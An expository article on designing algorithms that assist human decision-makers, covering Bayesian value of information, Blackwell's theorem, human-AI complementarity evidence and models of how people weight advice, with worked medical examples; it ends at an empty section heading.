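# Designing algorithms that help people choose: theory, behavioural assumptions and evidence

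## What it means for an algorithm to assist a choice

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer program supplies information or advice and a person makes the final choice. A typical case is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a suspected disease. A program compares the patient's laboratory results and medical record with many earlier cases and estimates a 50% chance of disease. The doctor reads that estimate, but has also talked with the patient and noticed signs of exhaustion that aren't in the record, and then decides whether to treat. A judge who sees a risk score before deciding on bail is in a similar position, as is a manager who gets a hiring recommendation along with the applications. The program's output matters only through what the person does with it, so a program that predicts well can still fail to improve decisions, or make them worse.

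Developers often build and judge such programs as if someone would carry out the output directly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model the whole chain from data to outcome instead, using five symbols:

- X is the data that go into the algorithm, here the laboratory results and the record.
- U is private information: what the person knows about the case and the algorithm does not, such as the exhaustion.
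- R is the message that the algorithm produces from X by some rule f, so that R = f(X). It may be a recommendation, a probability, a highlighted fact or a shortlist.
- D is the person's decision, with D = 1 for treating and D = 0 for not treating.
- Y is the outcome, scored so that higher is better. Y(1) is what happens if the doctor treats and Y(0) what happens if not.

The person sees R, U and perhaps parts of X. The designer wants to maximise the expected outcome E[Y(D)] but controls only the rule f.

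If an algorithm's output took effect directly, with no person involved, the best rule would be to treat each kind of case x for which the average effect of treatment, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is zero or more. McLaughlin and Spiess call this rule the automation benchmark.

The automation benchmark leaves out the value of what the doctor can learn beyond X. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) uses a choice that pays 20 in one state of the world and loses 30 in the other, against a safe option worth 0. In the doctor's case, treating an ill patient gains 20 and treating a healthy one loses 30. If the chance of illness is p, treating is worth 20p − 30(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 60%. The program's figure is 50%, so the automation benchmark is not to treat, and it earns 0. Now suppose that an examination rules the disease out in a third of these patients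 and raises its probability to 75% in the rest. Treating only the second group gains 7.5 per patient treated, so the examination is worth 5 per patient over the whole group, and no rule based on X alone can capture any of that gain.

The program made no mistake here. Its probability can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, the event occurs in 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70%. The 75% is the doctor's posterior, the probability someone holds after seeing new evidence, and it is based on evidence the program did not have.

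Private information is also one reason to hope for complementarity, where the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explain that beating only the unaided person is a weaker achievement, because when the algorithm is more accurate, people can improve just by copying it. It is then unclear why they are involved at all, except for legal or ethical reasons. But law and ethics often require a human decision, and in those settings improving on the unaided person is worthwhile even without complementarity.

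### Why an ideal person would make the problem easy

More information never leaves a doctor worse off, on average, if three conditions hold. First, the doctor is a Bayesian decision-maker, an idealised person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected value. Second, the doctor wants exactly what the designer wants. Third, reading, examining and thinking take no time or effort.

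The argument is short. Without the message, the doctor chooses the best action given U and gets max over d of E[Y(d) | U]. With the message, the doctor can choose a different action for each value of R, and the expected result satisfies

E[ max over d of E[Y(d) | U, R] | U ] ≥ max over d of E[Y(d) | U].

The right-hand side is what the doctor gets by choosing one action in advance and ignoring R. The doctor can still take that action after the message arrives, so the left-hand side cannot be smaller.

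The statistician David Blackwell proved a stronger result, which ranks sources of information. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, every expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell showed that this holds if someone could produce the second source from the first by adding noise, and he proved the converse for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

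*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the modern version of Blackwell's theorem, in which three statements about two sources of information are equivalent: the second source is a noisy version, or "garbling", of the first; every strategy that is feasible with the second is feasible with the first; and every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses, likes the first at least as much as the second. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds a version in terms of posterior beliefs, in which the better source spreads them further apart around the same average.

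The algorithm computes any message R = f(X) from X alone, so R is a garbling of X. No recommendation, score or summary can therefore serve an ideal doctor better than X itself, and full disclosure is best. Blackwell's ranking is only partial, so it cannot always be used to choose between two algorithms. When neither source is a garbling of the other, which one is more useful depends on the decision.

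### What happens when a condition fails

Real doctors do not meet the three conditions, and the harder design problems all come from dropping one of them.

Without Bayesian updating, a message can leave a person worse off. In Whitmeyer's example, the doctor starts at a 50% probability of disease and receives a message that either rules the disease out or should raise the probability to 56%. Neither result justifies treatment, so a doctor who updates correctly never treats and gets a payoff of 0, the same as without the message. A doctor who overreacts to the second result and moves to 62.5% will treat. Each of those treatments loses 1.875 on average, and the second result comes up in eight cases out of nine, so the message lowers this doctor's payoff by about 1.7 per patient on average.

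Reacting too little to evidence is less dangerous, but it can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose the doctor moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants. A detailed message puts the true probability at 0, 62.5% or 87.5%, equally often. The doctor should treat in the upper two cases, but in the middle one the doctor's estimate reaches only 56%, which is too low to treat, so the average gain is about 4.6. A cruder message that merges the upper two cases into a single 75% moves the doctor's estimate to 62.5%, which is enough to treat, and the average gain is 5. The doctor therefore does better with less detail, although either message is better than none. Whitmeyer proves more generally that, among updating rules that distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and is sometimes strictly useful.

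*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the person who supplies the data. Blackwell's guarantee that more informative data never increases expected loss requires the decision maker to choose the best action at every posterior. When a fixed rule determines the action, such as a significance test or a regulator's procedure, more informative data can shift beliefs to a point where the rule chooses badly. For rules that depend only on the posterior, the paper shows that the guarantee holds if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that posterior.

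A doctor whose aims differ from the designer's can cause the same loss without any error of reasoning. In the first example, a doctor who dreads missing a disease, and so treats whenever its probability is at least 55%, will correctly update to 56% and treat, losing the same 1.7 per patient by the designer's measure. The third condition, that thinking takes no effort, matters because the doctor often has to work to get U. If a recommendation not to treat leads the doctor to skip the examination, the 5 per patient that the examination was worth is lost.

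*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people moved their beliefs less than AI predictions warranted and put in less effort when the AI was confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who double-count evidence that they and the program share, an error known as correlation neglect. It defines the benefit of assistance as the value the program's message adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the message badly. Assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds the added value. Even an accurate program can easily do harm if the person already knows most of what it reports, because the message then adds little value to offset the penalty.

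### How often assistance disappoints

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 29 articles on AI systems that explain their output. In 59 of 63 experiments, people did better with the AI's prediction or an explanation than without. But the assisted person outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, a result called complementarity, in only 16 of the 53 experiments that allowed this comparison. (McLaughlin and Spiess give the 53 as articles, but they are experiments.) All 16 came from two articles, one on judging texts and one on guessing ages from photographs, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of task. Three years later, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, still described complementarity as rarely observed.

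*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review, reached a similar result. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the combination of human and AI performed better.

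| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human alone beats the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

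The losses occur in decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, show a gain, but it is based on 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the program. They cite two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, shown in the last two rows, in which the program had the same standalone accuracy (how often it is right when judged without a person) of 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and assisted people 69%, a large improvement but still below the program. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and assisted people 90%, so only this task showed complementarity, with assisted people doing better than either people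 or the program alone.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative systems, and used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people did better with AI than alone (g = +0.53). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Results tended to be better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The human checks on the agents' work were small and results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is a reliable guide to how a particular system will perform. It is still striking that the same pattern appeared with almost entirely different studies and technology.

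The experiments may also understate how well people can work with an algorithm. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 told participants whether their answers were right. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, which gives people little chance to learn when the program errs. Among studies that provided explanations, the effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was about +0.30 with such feedback and −0.31 without. No study varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments might explain the gap.

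There is also evidence that human and AI judgments together contain more information than either does alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI make different errors. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when a statistical formula combines independent judgments. The gains are much less reliable when a person combines them, which suggests that much of the potential gain is lost between the message R and the decision D.

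### The designer's steps

In Stanford University's *Researchers develop AI approach with human decision-makers in mind*, Spiess says the debate over whether AI is better than people is misplaced and would rather ask, "What are the complementary uses of AI?" The designer's work starts with the objective. Someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome Y and how bad each kind of mistake is, then score the decisions people make instead of the program's predictions. Some researchers call this score team utility.

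The designer then models the person: what information they have that the program lacks, how much a message changes their judgement, when they stop looking for themselves, and what they want. It makes sense to choose the form of help only after this step, because different failures need different remedies. A doctor who adjusts their judgement only half as much as the evidence warrants does better with a cruder message. If a doctor skips the examination, it might be enough to withhold the recommendation until the examination is over.

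Any such model of a person may be wrong, so the last step is to test the help, ideally by assigning it at random and measuring how the person performs alone, how the algorithm performs alone and how the two perform together. Researchers often don't measure the algorithm's performance alone. Fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes in the 2026 review had that measurement, and without it nobody can tell whether an improvement amounts to complementarity.

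## Setting the objective: better choices instead of better predictions

When a person makes the final decision, a model's error does harm only if the person goes along with it, and a correct answer helps only if the person would otherwise have been wrong. Training a model for standalone accuracy counts every error equally, so it may favour the more accurate of two models even when the other would lead to better decisions.

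### Why the more accurate model can be the worse assistant

Suppose a person faces 100 cases. They recognise 60 as familiar and always get those right, and they follow the algorithm's advice on the other 40. Model A is right on 95% of the familiar cases and 70% of the unfamiliar ones, so it gets 57 + 28 = 85 right alone. Model B is right on 75% and 90%, so it gets 45 + 36 = 81. With A's help the person gets 60 + 28 = 88 right, and with B's help 60 + 36 = 96. Model A does better alone only because it gets 12 more familiar cases right, and the person didn't need help with those.

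The example assumes that the person knows which cases they can handle. Someone who can't tell the cases apart and follows the advice everywhere scores 85 with A and 81 with B, so A is the better assistant for them. If the person recognises a share k of the familiar cases and follows the advice on the rest, the scores are 85 + 3k and 81 + 15k, so B is better when k is above one third. The value of advice therefore depends on which cases the person leaves to the algorithm and how good the advice is in those cases.

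The example also assumes that the person treats both models alike. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, cite evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel confident. In their model, the chance that someone follows the AI's advice when unsure equals the share of cases they feel confident about on which the AI agrees with them. Model B disagrees on a quarter of the familiar cases, so the person would follow it on only 75% of the unfamiliar ones, against 95% for A. If the person alone would get half of the unfamiliar cases right, the scores become 92 with B and 87.6 with A, so B is still better but its lead has almost halved.

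Their remedy is to train one model to imitate people where people are confident and another to be accurate where people are unsure, then show the advice of the more confident model. In simulated decisions about photographs of dogs and everyday objects, based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised assisted accuracy from 69% with a standard model to 75%. But the pair of models scored 83% without the person, so the result falls short of complementarity. Imitation does not reduce accuracy in the simulation because the simulated people ignore advice whenever they feel confident. In practice, it would remove a chance to correct confident mistakes.

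Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, tested a simpler method. They assume that people take advice when their confidence in their own judgement is below some threshold, and they train a single model, weighting each case by the chance that the person will take advice on it. In the example above, the 60 familiar cases would get no weight and the 40 unfamiliar ones full weight. In randomised experiments, people decided significantly more accurately with this model than with one trained for standalone accuracy, and most of the gain came from cases where they were less confident. This is direct evidence that the effect in the two-model example occurs with real people.

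### Including effort and the cost of mistakes

Counting correct decisions leaves out the person's time and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include both in their measure of team utility. The message R consists of a recommended answer and the model's confidence in it, p. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving costs λ in effort, and a person who solves is right with probability s. The expected payoffs are:

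- Accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β
- Solve: s − (1 − s)β − λ = (1 + β)s − β − λ

A rational person who trusts the stated confidence accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which means when

p ≥ c = s − λ/(1 + β).

For example, suppose the person is always right when they solve a case (s = 1), a mistake subtracts 1 from the payoff, and solving subtracts 0.5. Then the threshold c is 75%, and solving is always worth 0.5.

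To turn this into a training objective, let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A case then adds (1 + β)q − β to the total if the person accepts and the fixed amount (1 + β)s − β − λ if the person solves. The model's accuracy below the threshold doesn't affect the total, so it is worth giving up some accuracy there to get more cases right above the threshold. Mahmood and colleagues concentrate training on cases where the person is unsure. Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally good at every case, so their objective favours cases where the model can be confident.

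They tested the objective on two artificial datasets and four real ones: German credit records, FICO credit risk, criminal reoffending, and hospital deaths in the MIMIC-3 database. The table compares linear models trained in the usual way with models retrained for team utility, using the payoffs in the example above. Expected utility is calculated from the model's own probabilities, as in the formula, while earned utility depends on whether each decision was right or wrong.

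| Dataset | Usual accuracy | Change in accuracy | Usual expected utility | Change in expected utility | Change in earned utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 0.858 | −0.165 | 0.524 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.885 | −0.020 | 0.687 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| MIMIC-3 | 0.881 | −0.004 | 0.694 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | 0.485 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
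| FICO | 0.729 | −0.247 | 0.487 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0.529 | 0 | −0.019 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets, but earned utility rose only on the artificial dataset the researchers had designed to illustrate their idea. A small neural network did somewhat better on the artificial data, but its earned utility also fell on all four real datasets.

On FICO, the usual model gave an expected utility of 0.487, less than the 0.5 a person would get by solving every case without it. Retraining raised this to exactly 0.5 because the best model it found was never confident enough for the person to accept its answer, so the person solved every case alone. The model was more useful to less skilled people. When they were right only 80% of the time, retraining raised expected utility on FICO from 0.257 to 0.390.

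One reason training on this objective was hard is that utility is constant wherever the person solves the case. A new model is uncertain about almost everything, so the person solves almost every case, and small changes to the model don't affect the score. The training procedure therefore can't tell which changes would improve the model. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

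The other difficulty was the gap between expected and earned utility. They suspected that training had got stuck on poor solutions, so they cut the datasets down to two features and searched exhaustively through the possible linear models. The gap remained. One possible cause is the formula for expected utility, which can give a model a higher score for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the model is right on 80% of some group of cases and the person accepts its answer on all of them. With a stated confidence of 80%, expected utility averages 0.36 per case. With a stated confidence of 100%, it averages 0.60, although every decision is the same and the person earns 0.60 either way.

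Bansal and colleagues ran no experiments with people, and their results don't establish that this form of training improves real decisions. The derivation is still useful because it requires the designer to quantify the harm of a mistake and the value of the person's time before choosing a model.

### What a message adds to what the person knows

Team utility depends on one particular way of responding to advice. A more general question is how much a message could improve decisions if the person used it perfectly. The Bayesian framework of Amin and colleagues answers this by defining the value of a signal S as the gain from choosing after seeing it instead of before. In terms of the outcome Y, this is

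v(S) = E[ max over d of E[Y(d) | S] ] − max over d of E[Y(d)].

The doctor's examination in the earlier example has a value of 5 per patient.

Let H stand for everything the person knows before the message arrives, which includes U and any parts of X they have seen. The marginal value of the message R is what it adds to that knowledge:

v(R | H) = v(H, R) − v(H).

A designer of assistance should care about v(R | H), but testing the algorithm alone measures something closer to v(R). In the two-model example, if the person alone would get half of the unfamiliar cases right, they would make 80 correct decisions without help. Model A adds 8 and Model B adds 16, even though Model A is more accurate.

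Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a report's marginal value to its standalone value, v(R | H) / v(R), can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio is low when the report mostly repeats what the person already knows. For example, if a radiologist has already seen exactly what the program reports in nine cases out of ten, and knows nothing about the tenth, the report adds only a tenth of its standalone value. The amount of overlap between human and AI information varies between fields.

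High ratios arise when two pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the program each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent given the patient's true condition. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 60%, as in the earlier example, neither flag alone can change the decision, so each has a standalone value of zero. In every 100,000 patients, both flag 49 ill patients and about 10 healthy ones. Treating these patients is worth 680 at the same payoffs as before (20 and −30).

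The proof uses a more artificial case to show that the ratio can take any value above 1. The program reports the answer to a yes-or-no question, but a switch that only the person can see sometimes reverses the report. If the switch is almost never on, the report is worth about as much alone as it is to the person. As the share of time it is on approaches half, the report alone becomes almost worthless, but the person can still decode it, so the ratio grows without limit.

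Better standalone performance is poor evidence that a new model helps people more, since the model may have improved only at what people already know.

### When a combination can beat both

The marginal value is the most the message can add, and reaching it requires combining the two sources correctly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) study when complementarity is possible by dividing cases into kinds. On cases of kind i, the algorithm has an average loss of a_i and the unaided person has an average loss of h_i. They assume that the assisted person's loss depends only on these two numbers and always lies between them, so it can be written as (1 − w_i)a_i + w_i h_i, where w_i is the weight on the person's own judgement.

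They illustrate this with a doctor who grades the severity of a disease and is wrong by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm that is wrong by 0.5. Half the patients are of one kind and half of another, and each pair of numbers in the table gives one figure for each kind.

| Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Average assisted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
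| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctor relies on whichever source is worse and performs worse than either source alone. In the middle row, the doctor judges better when to rely on the algorithm, which brings the loss close to the algorithm's. Only the bottom row shows complementarity. The doctor relies on the algorithm exactly as in the middle row, but the two now have more distinct strengths.

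When the algorithm is better on average, complementarity requires

(h̄ − ā) · E[w] < Cov(w, a − h),

where h̄ and ā are the average losses and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The person has to lean on their own judgement where the algorithm does relatively badly, and do so strongly enough to make up for being worse on average. It follows that someone who gives the algorithm the same weight on every case can't achieve complementarity. Nor can anyone if the algorithm, or the person, is better on every kind of case. Complementarity also can't come with an improvement over the unaided person on every kind of case, because the algorithm would then have to be better everywhere. In the bottom row, the doctor's loss on the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the kinds of case correspond to groups of people, such as ethnic groups,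 a better average can hide harm to one of them.

The analysis above assumes that the assisted loss lies between the other two, but private information can make this assumption false. In the rare-disease example, two estimates of 6.5% correctly combine into 83.1%, far above either one. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, a rule that always returns a probability between the two it receives can't beat the better of them on any single case, because the truth is 0 or 1 and the closer estimate is already as near as the rule can get. The rule can still beat both sources on average if the better source varies from case to case, which is how complementarity arises in the bottom row.

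### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that combining judgements can give less accurate decisions than following the least accurate source alone, even when every source gives calibrated probabilities. The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes such probabilities from two or more sources and returns a yes or a no. A rule is called reliable if, in every situation, it is right at least as often as the least accurate source. Every reliable rule in effect always follows the same source, except possibly when another source is completely certain.

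A small example built in the same way as their proof has 20 patients:

| Patients | True condition | Doctor's probability of illness | Algorithm's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 1/3 | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| 1 | Ill | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 7 | Ill | 1 | 7/9 | 8/9 |
| 2 | Healthy | 7/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 1 | Ill | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 7 | Ill | 7/9 | 1 | 8/9 |

Both sources are calibrated. For example, one of the three patients to whom the doctor gives a probability of 1/3 is ill, as are seven of the nine to whom the doctor gives 7/9. Each source alone classifies 17 of the 20 patients correctly. Averaging their probabilities classifies only 16 correctly, because it classifies all four healthy patients as ill, and following the more confident source leads to the same four mistakes. A probability of 7/9 is correct over all the patients who receive it, but not over the subset on whom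 the other source disagrees.

With joint data, the problem in the same table can be solved. A hospital that had recorded both probabilities and the outcomes would notice that patients given 1/3 by one source and 7/9 by the other were always healthy, and could classify all 20 patients correctly. A person who knows that the errors are independent can combine the judgements without such records, as in the rare-disease example. Private information can also help. The theorem covers rules that use only the probabilities, while a real doctor also knows which symptoms led to the 1/3 and may know that the program handles those symptoms badly.

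The result applies only when performance is measured by counting right and wrong answers. With squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse source. Whether the theorem extends to more than two categories is an open question. The exception for certainty also suggests that one side could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask how much a person needs to know about the algorithm to be sure of a benefit. They study numerical forecasts scored by squared error. If the person knows exactly how both forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in the algorithm's forecast allows an improvement. Now suppose the person knows only that the covariance between the algorithm's forecast and the truth is at least δ. Let γ be the covariance between the two sides'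 errors, and n the share of the variance in the person's own forecast that is noise. A guaranteed improvement then exists only if

γ < δ · n.

If the errors are negatively correlated, the condition always holds. The more the person and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes, the better the algorithm or the worse the person must be for it to hold. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves a similar limit for classification. Once the correlation between errors reaches a critical level, no rule that combines answers by their confidence can beat the better source.

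Byun and Wilder found that people and large language models made positively correlated errors when forecasting world events and social-science results. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. A designer can measure how often a person and a model disagree just by asking both about the same cases. To learn which to believe when they disagree, the designer also needs records of the outcomes, which are often slow or expensive to collect.

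## Modelling how people combine advice with what they know

A designer can use records of past cases to find the best way to combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's. But to predict what the person will do with a message, the designer needs a model that allows for mistakes. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, used what is now the standard model of this kind to test psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates (how common something is) when they revise their beliefs. Grether confirmed the claim for people who were inexperienced or had no money at stake.

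The formula works with odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, a doctor starts from the odds of illness given everything they already know, H, and multiplies them by the message's likelihood ratio. This is how many times more likely the message R is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the formula puts a weight on each part:

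log(posterior odds) = w_H · log[P(ill | H) / P(healthy | H)] + w_R · log[P(R | ill, H) / P(R | healthy, H)]

Suppose a doctor's own knowledge puts the chance of illness at 20%, or 1 to 4, and the program's message has a likelihood ratio of 16. The correct odds are then 4 to 1. Other weights lead elsewhere:

| Weight on own knowledge, w_H | Weight on message, w_R | Doctor's posterior | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
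| 1 | 1 | 80% | Bayesian updating |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | Under-response to the message |
| 1 | 1.5 | 94% | Over-reliance on the message |
| 0 | 1 | 94% | Ignoring one's own knowledge |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | Under-response to both |

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call it automation neglect when w_R is smaller than w_H and automation bias when it is larger. Two different mistakes in the table produce the same 94%, so we can't work out someone's weights from a single case. Estimating them requires many cases, preferably ones that the same person has judged both with and without the message.

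A doctor who under-responds to the message, with w_H = 1 and w_R between 0 and 1, always moves towards the correct figure and never past it, so if the message changes the doctor's decision, the new decision is the one that the full evidence supports. Over-reliance can lead to the wrong decision. For example, if treatment makes sense only above 90%, the doctor in the third row treats a patient whose true probability is 80%. So when a program's help makes decisions worse in some kinds of case, under-response can't be the whole explanation.

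### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect can do harm even when both weights are 1. Suppose a doctor starts at even odds that a patient has a disease and sees a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability to 80%. A program then reports 80%, calculated from the same test, so its report adds no new information. The doctor takes the report as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, reaching 16 to 1, or 94%. If the threshold for treatment is 90%, the doctor now treats the patient, even though the probability is still 80%.

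The doctor's mistake is to leave H out of the likelihood ratio, using P(R | ill) / P(R | healthy), which is 4. Someone who already knows the test result could have predicted the program's report whether or not the patient was ill, so the correct ratio is 1.

Giving advice too little weight can partly hide this error. If the doctor double-counts the shared test but gives the message only half weight, the odds reach 8 to 1, or 89%, just short of the threshold. Training that persuaded this doctor to trust the program more, without mentioning the overlap, would lead to the unjustified treatment.

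Correlation neglect can also move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have some condition. A doctor looks at an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while a program analyses the same X-ray and reports 40%. Because 40% is above the base rate, it is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so a doctor who treats it as independent raises the estimate to 73%. But hospital records might show that only 45% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition, in which case the doctor should have lowered the estimate slightly.

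### How overlap changes the value of help

The Bayesian framework of Amin and colleagues shows how much shared evidence it takes to spoil a program's help. A person estimates a number, such as the severity of a disease, and is penalised by the square of the error. The evidence consists of many small, independent cues. The person and the program each see some of these cues and average what they see.

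The model measures knowledge by its precision, one divided by the variance of the error. Let τ_0 be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H the precision of the person's cues and τ_R the precision of the program's cues. A better program draws on more cues and has a higher τ_R. The overlap coefficient, written ρ here, is the share of the program's cues that the person already has.

The person knows how accurate each source is but treats them as independent. The expected losses are:

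- Person alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_H)
- Program alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_R)
- Assisted person: 1/T + 2ρτ_R/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_R

The first part of the assisted loss, 1/T, is the loss the person would incur if the two sources were independent. The second part is the additional loss caused by their overlap.

For squared error, the penalty subtracted from the message's marginal value is the average squared distance between the person's decision and the ideal one. For example, suppose τ_0 = τ_H = 1, τ_R = 0.5 and ρ = 2/3. A person who used the message perfectly would cut their expected loss from 0.500 to 0.483. Double-counting adds 0.024, which brings the expected loss to 0.507, slightly worse than without help.

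If ρ is below one half, assistance always beats the person alone, however weak the program. Above one half, it does so only when

τ_R > (2ρ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H).

The program alone beats the assisted person when

2ρτ_R(τ_0 + τ_R) > τ_H(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_R).

Complementarity requires a program good enough to pass the first threshold but not the second. No such program exists once ρ reaches 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), which is 0.75 when τ_0 and τ_H are both 1. With those values, the best arrangement depends on the program's precision as follows:

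| Overlap ρ | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | Program alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low) | Never | τ_R below 1.55 | τ_R above 1.55 |
| 0.67 (medium) | τ_R below 0.67 | τ_R from 0.67 to 1.11 | τ_R above 1.11 |
| 0.85 (high) | τ_R below 1 | Never | τ_R above 1 |

With medium overlap, an early version of a program may do harm and a later one may help, even though people use both the same way. With high overlap, the program should take over as soon as it is more accurate than the person, and until then the person is better off not seeing its output.

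Amin and colleagues suggest training a program to predict what people miss. A display that separates new information from old might also help. In the model, the program reports a single average, so even an ideal person can't fully pick out the cues they haven't seen.

### Whether automation wins in the end

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows from the second threshold, because its left-hand side grows with the square of τ_R and its right-hand side grows only in proportion to τ_R. As τ_R increases, the program alone eventually does better. This conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold.

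The program alone can win only if the two sources overlap. If ρ is zero, the person's assumption that the sources are independent is correct, and the left-hand side is always zero.

The program also needs enough room to improve. It can use only the cues available to it, which exclude U, the things only the person can observe. Suppose that in the low-overlap row, all the records and laboratory results would give the program a precision of 1.2, so it never reaches 1.55. At its best, its expected loss is 0.455, compared with 0.418 for the assisted person and 0.500 for the person alone, so complementarity is permanent. The model includes a limit of this kind, but the claim of inevitability leaves it out.

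The overlap has to stay the same as well. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that each new version of the program draws more cues at random from the same pool, so the fraction the person already knows hardly changes. A new sensor or a shift in how doctors work could change that fraction.

There is evidence that people's use of AI changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The rejection rates measure agreement with the AI, so the radiologists may have learned when it was right, or they may simply have become less inclined to question it. Only learning when the AI was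 right would raise the threshold for automation.

Even past that threshold, people in the low- and medium-overlap rows do better with assistance than without it, which matters where the law requires a human to make the decision.

### What radiologists did with AI predictions

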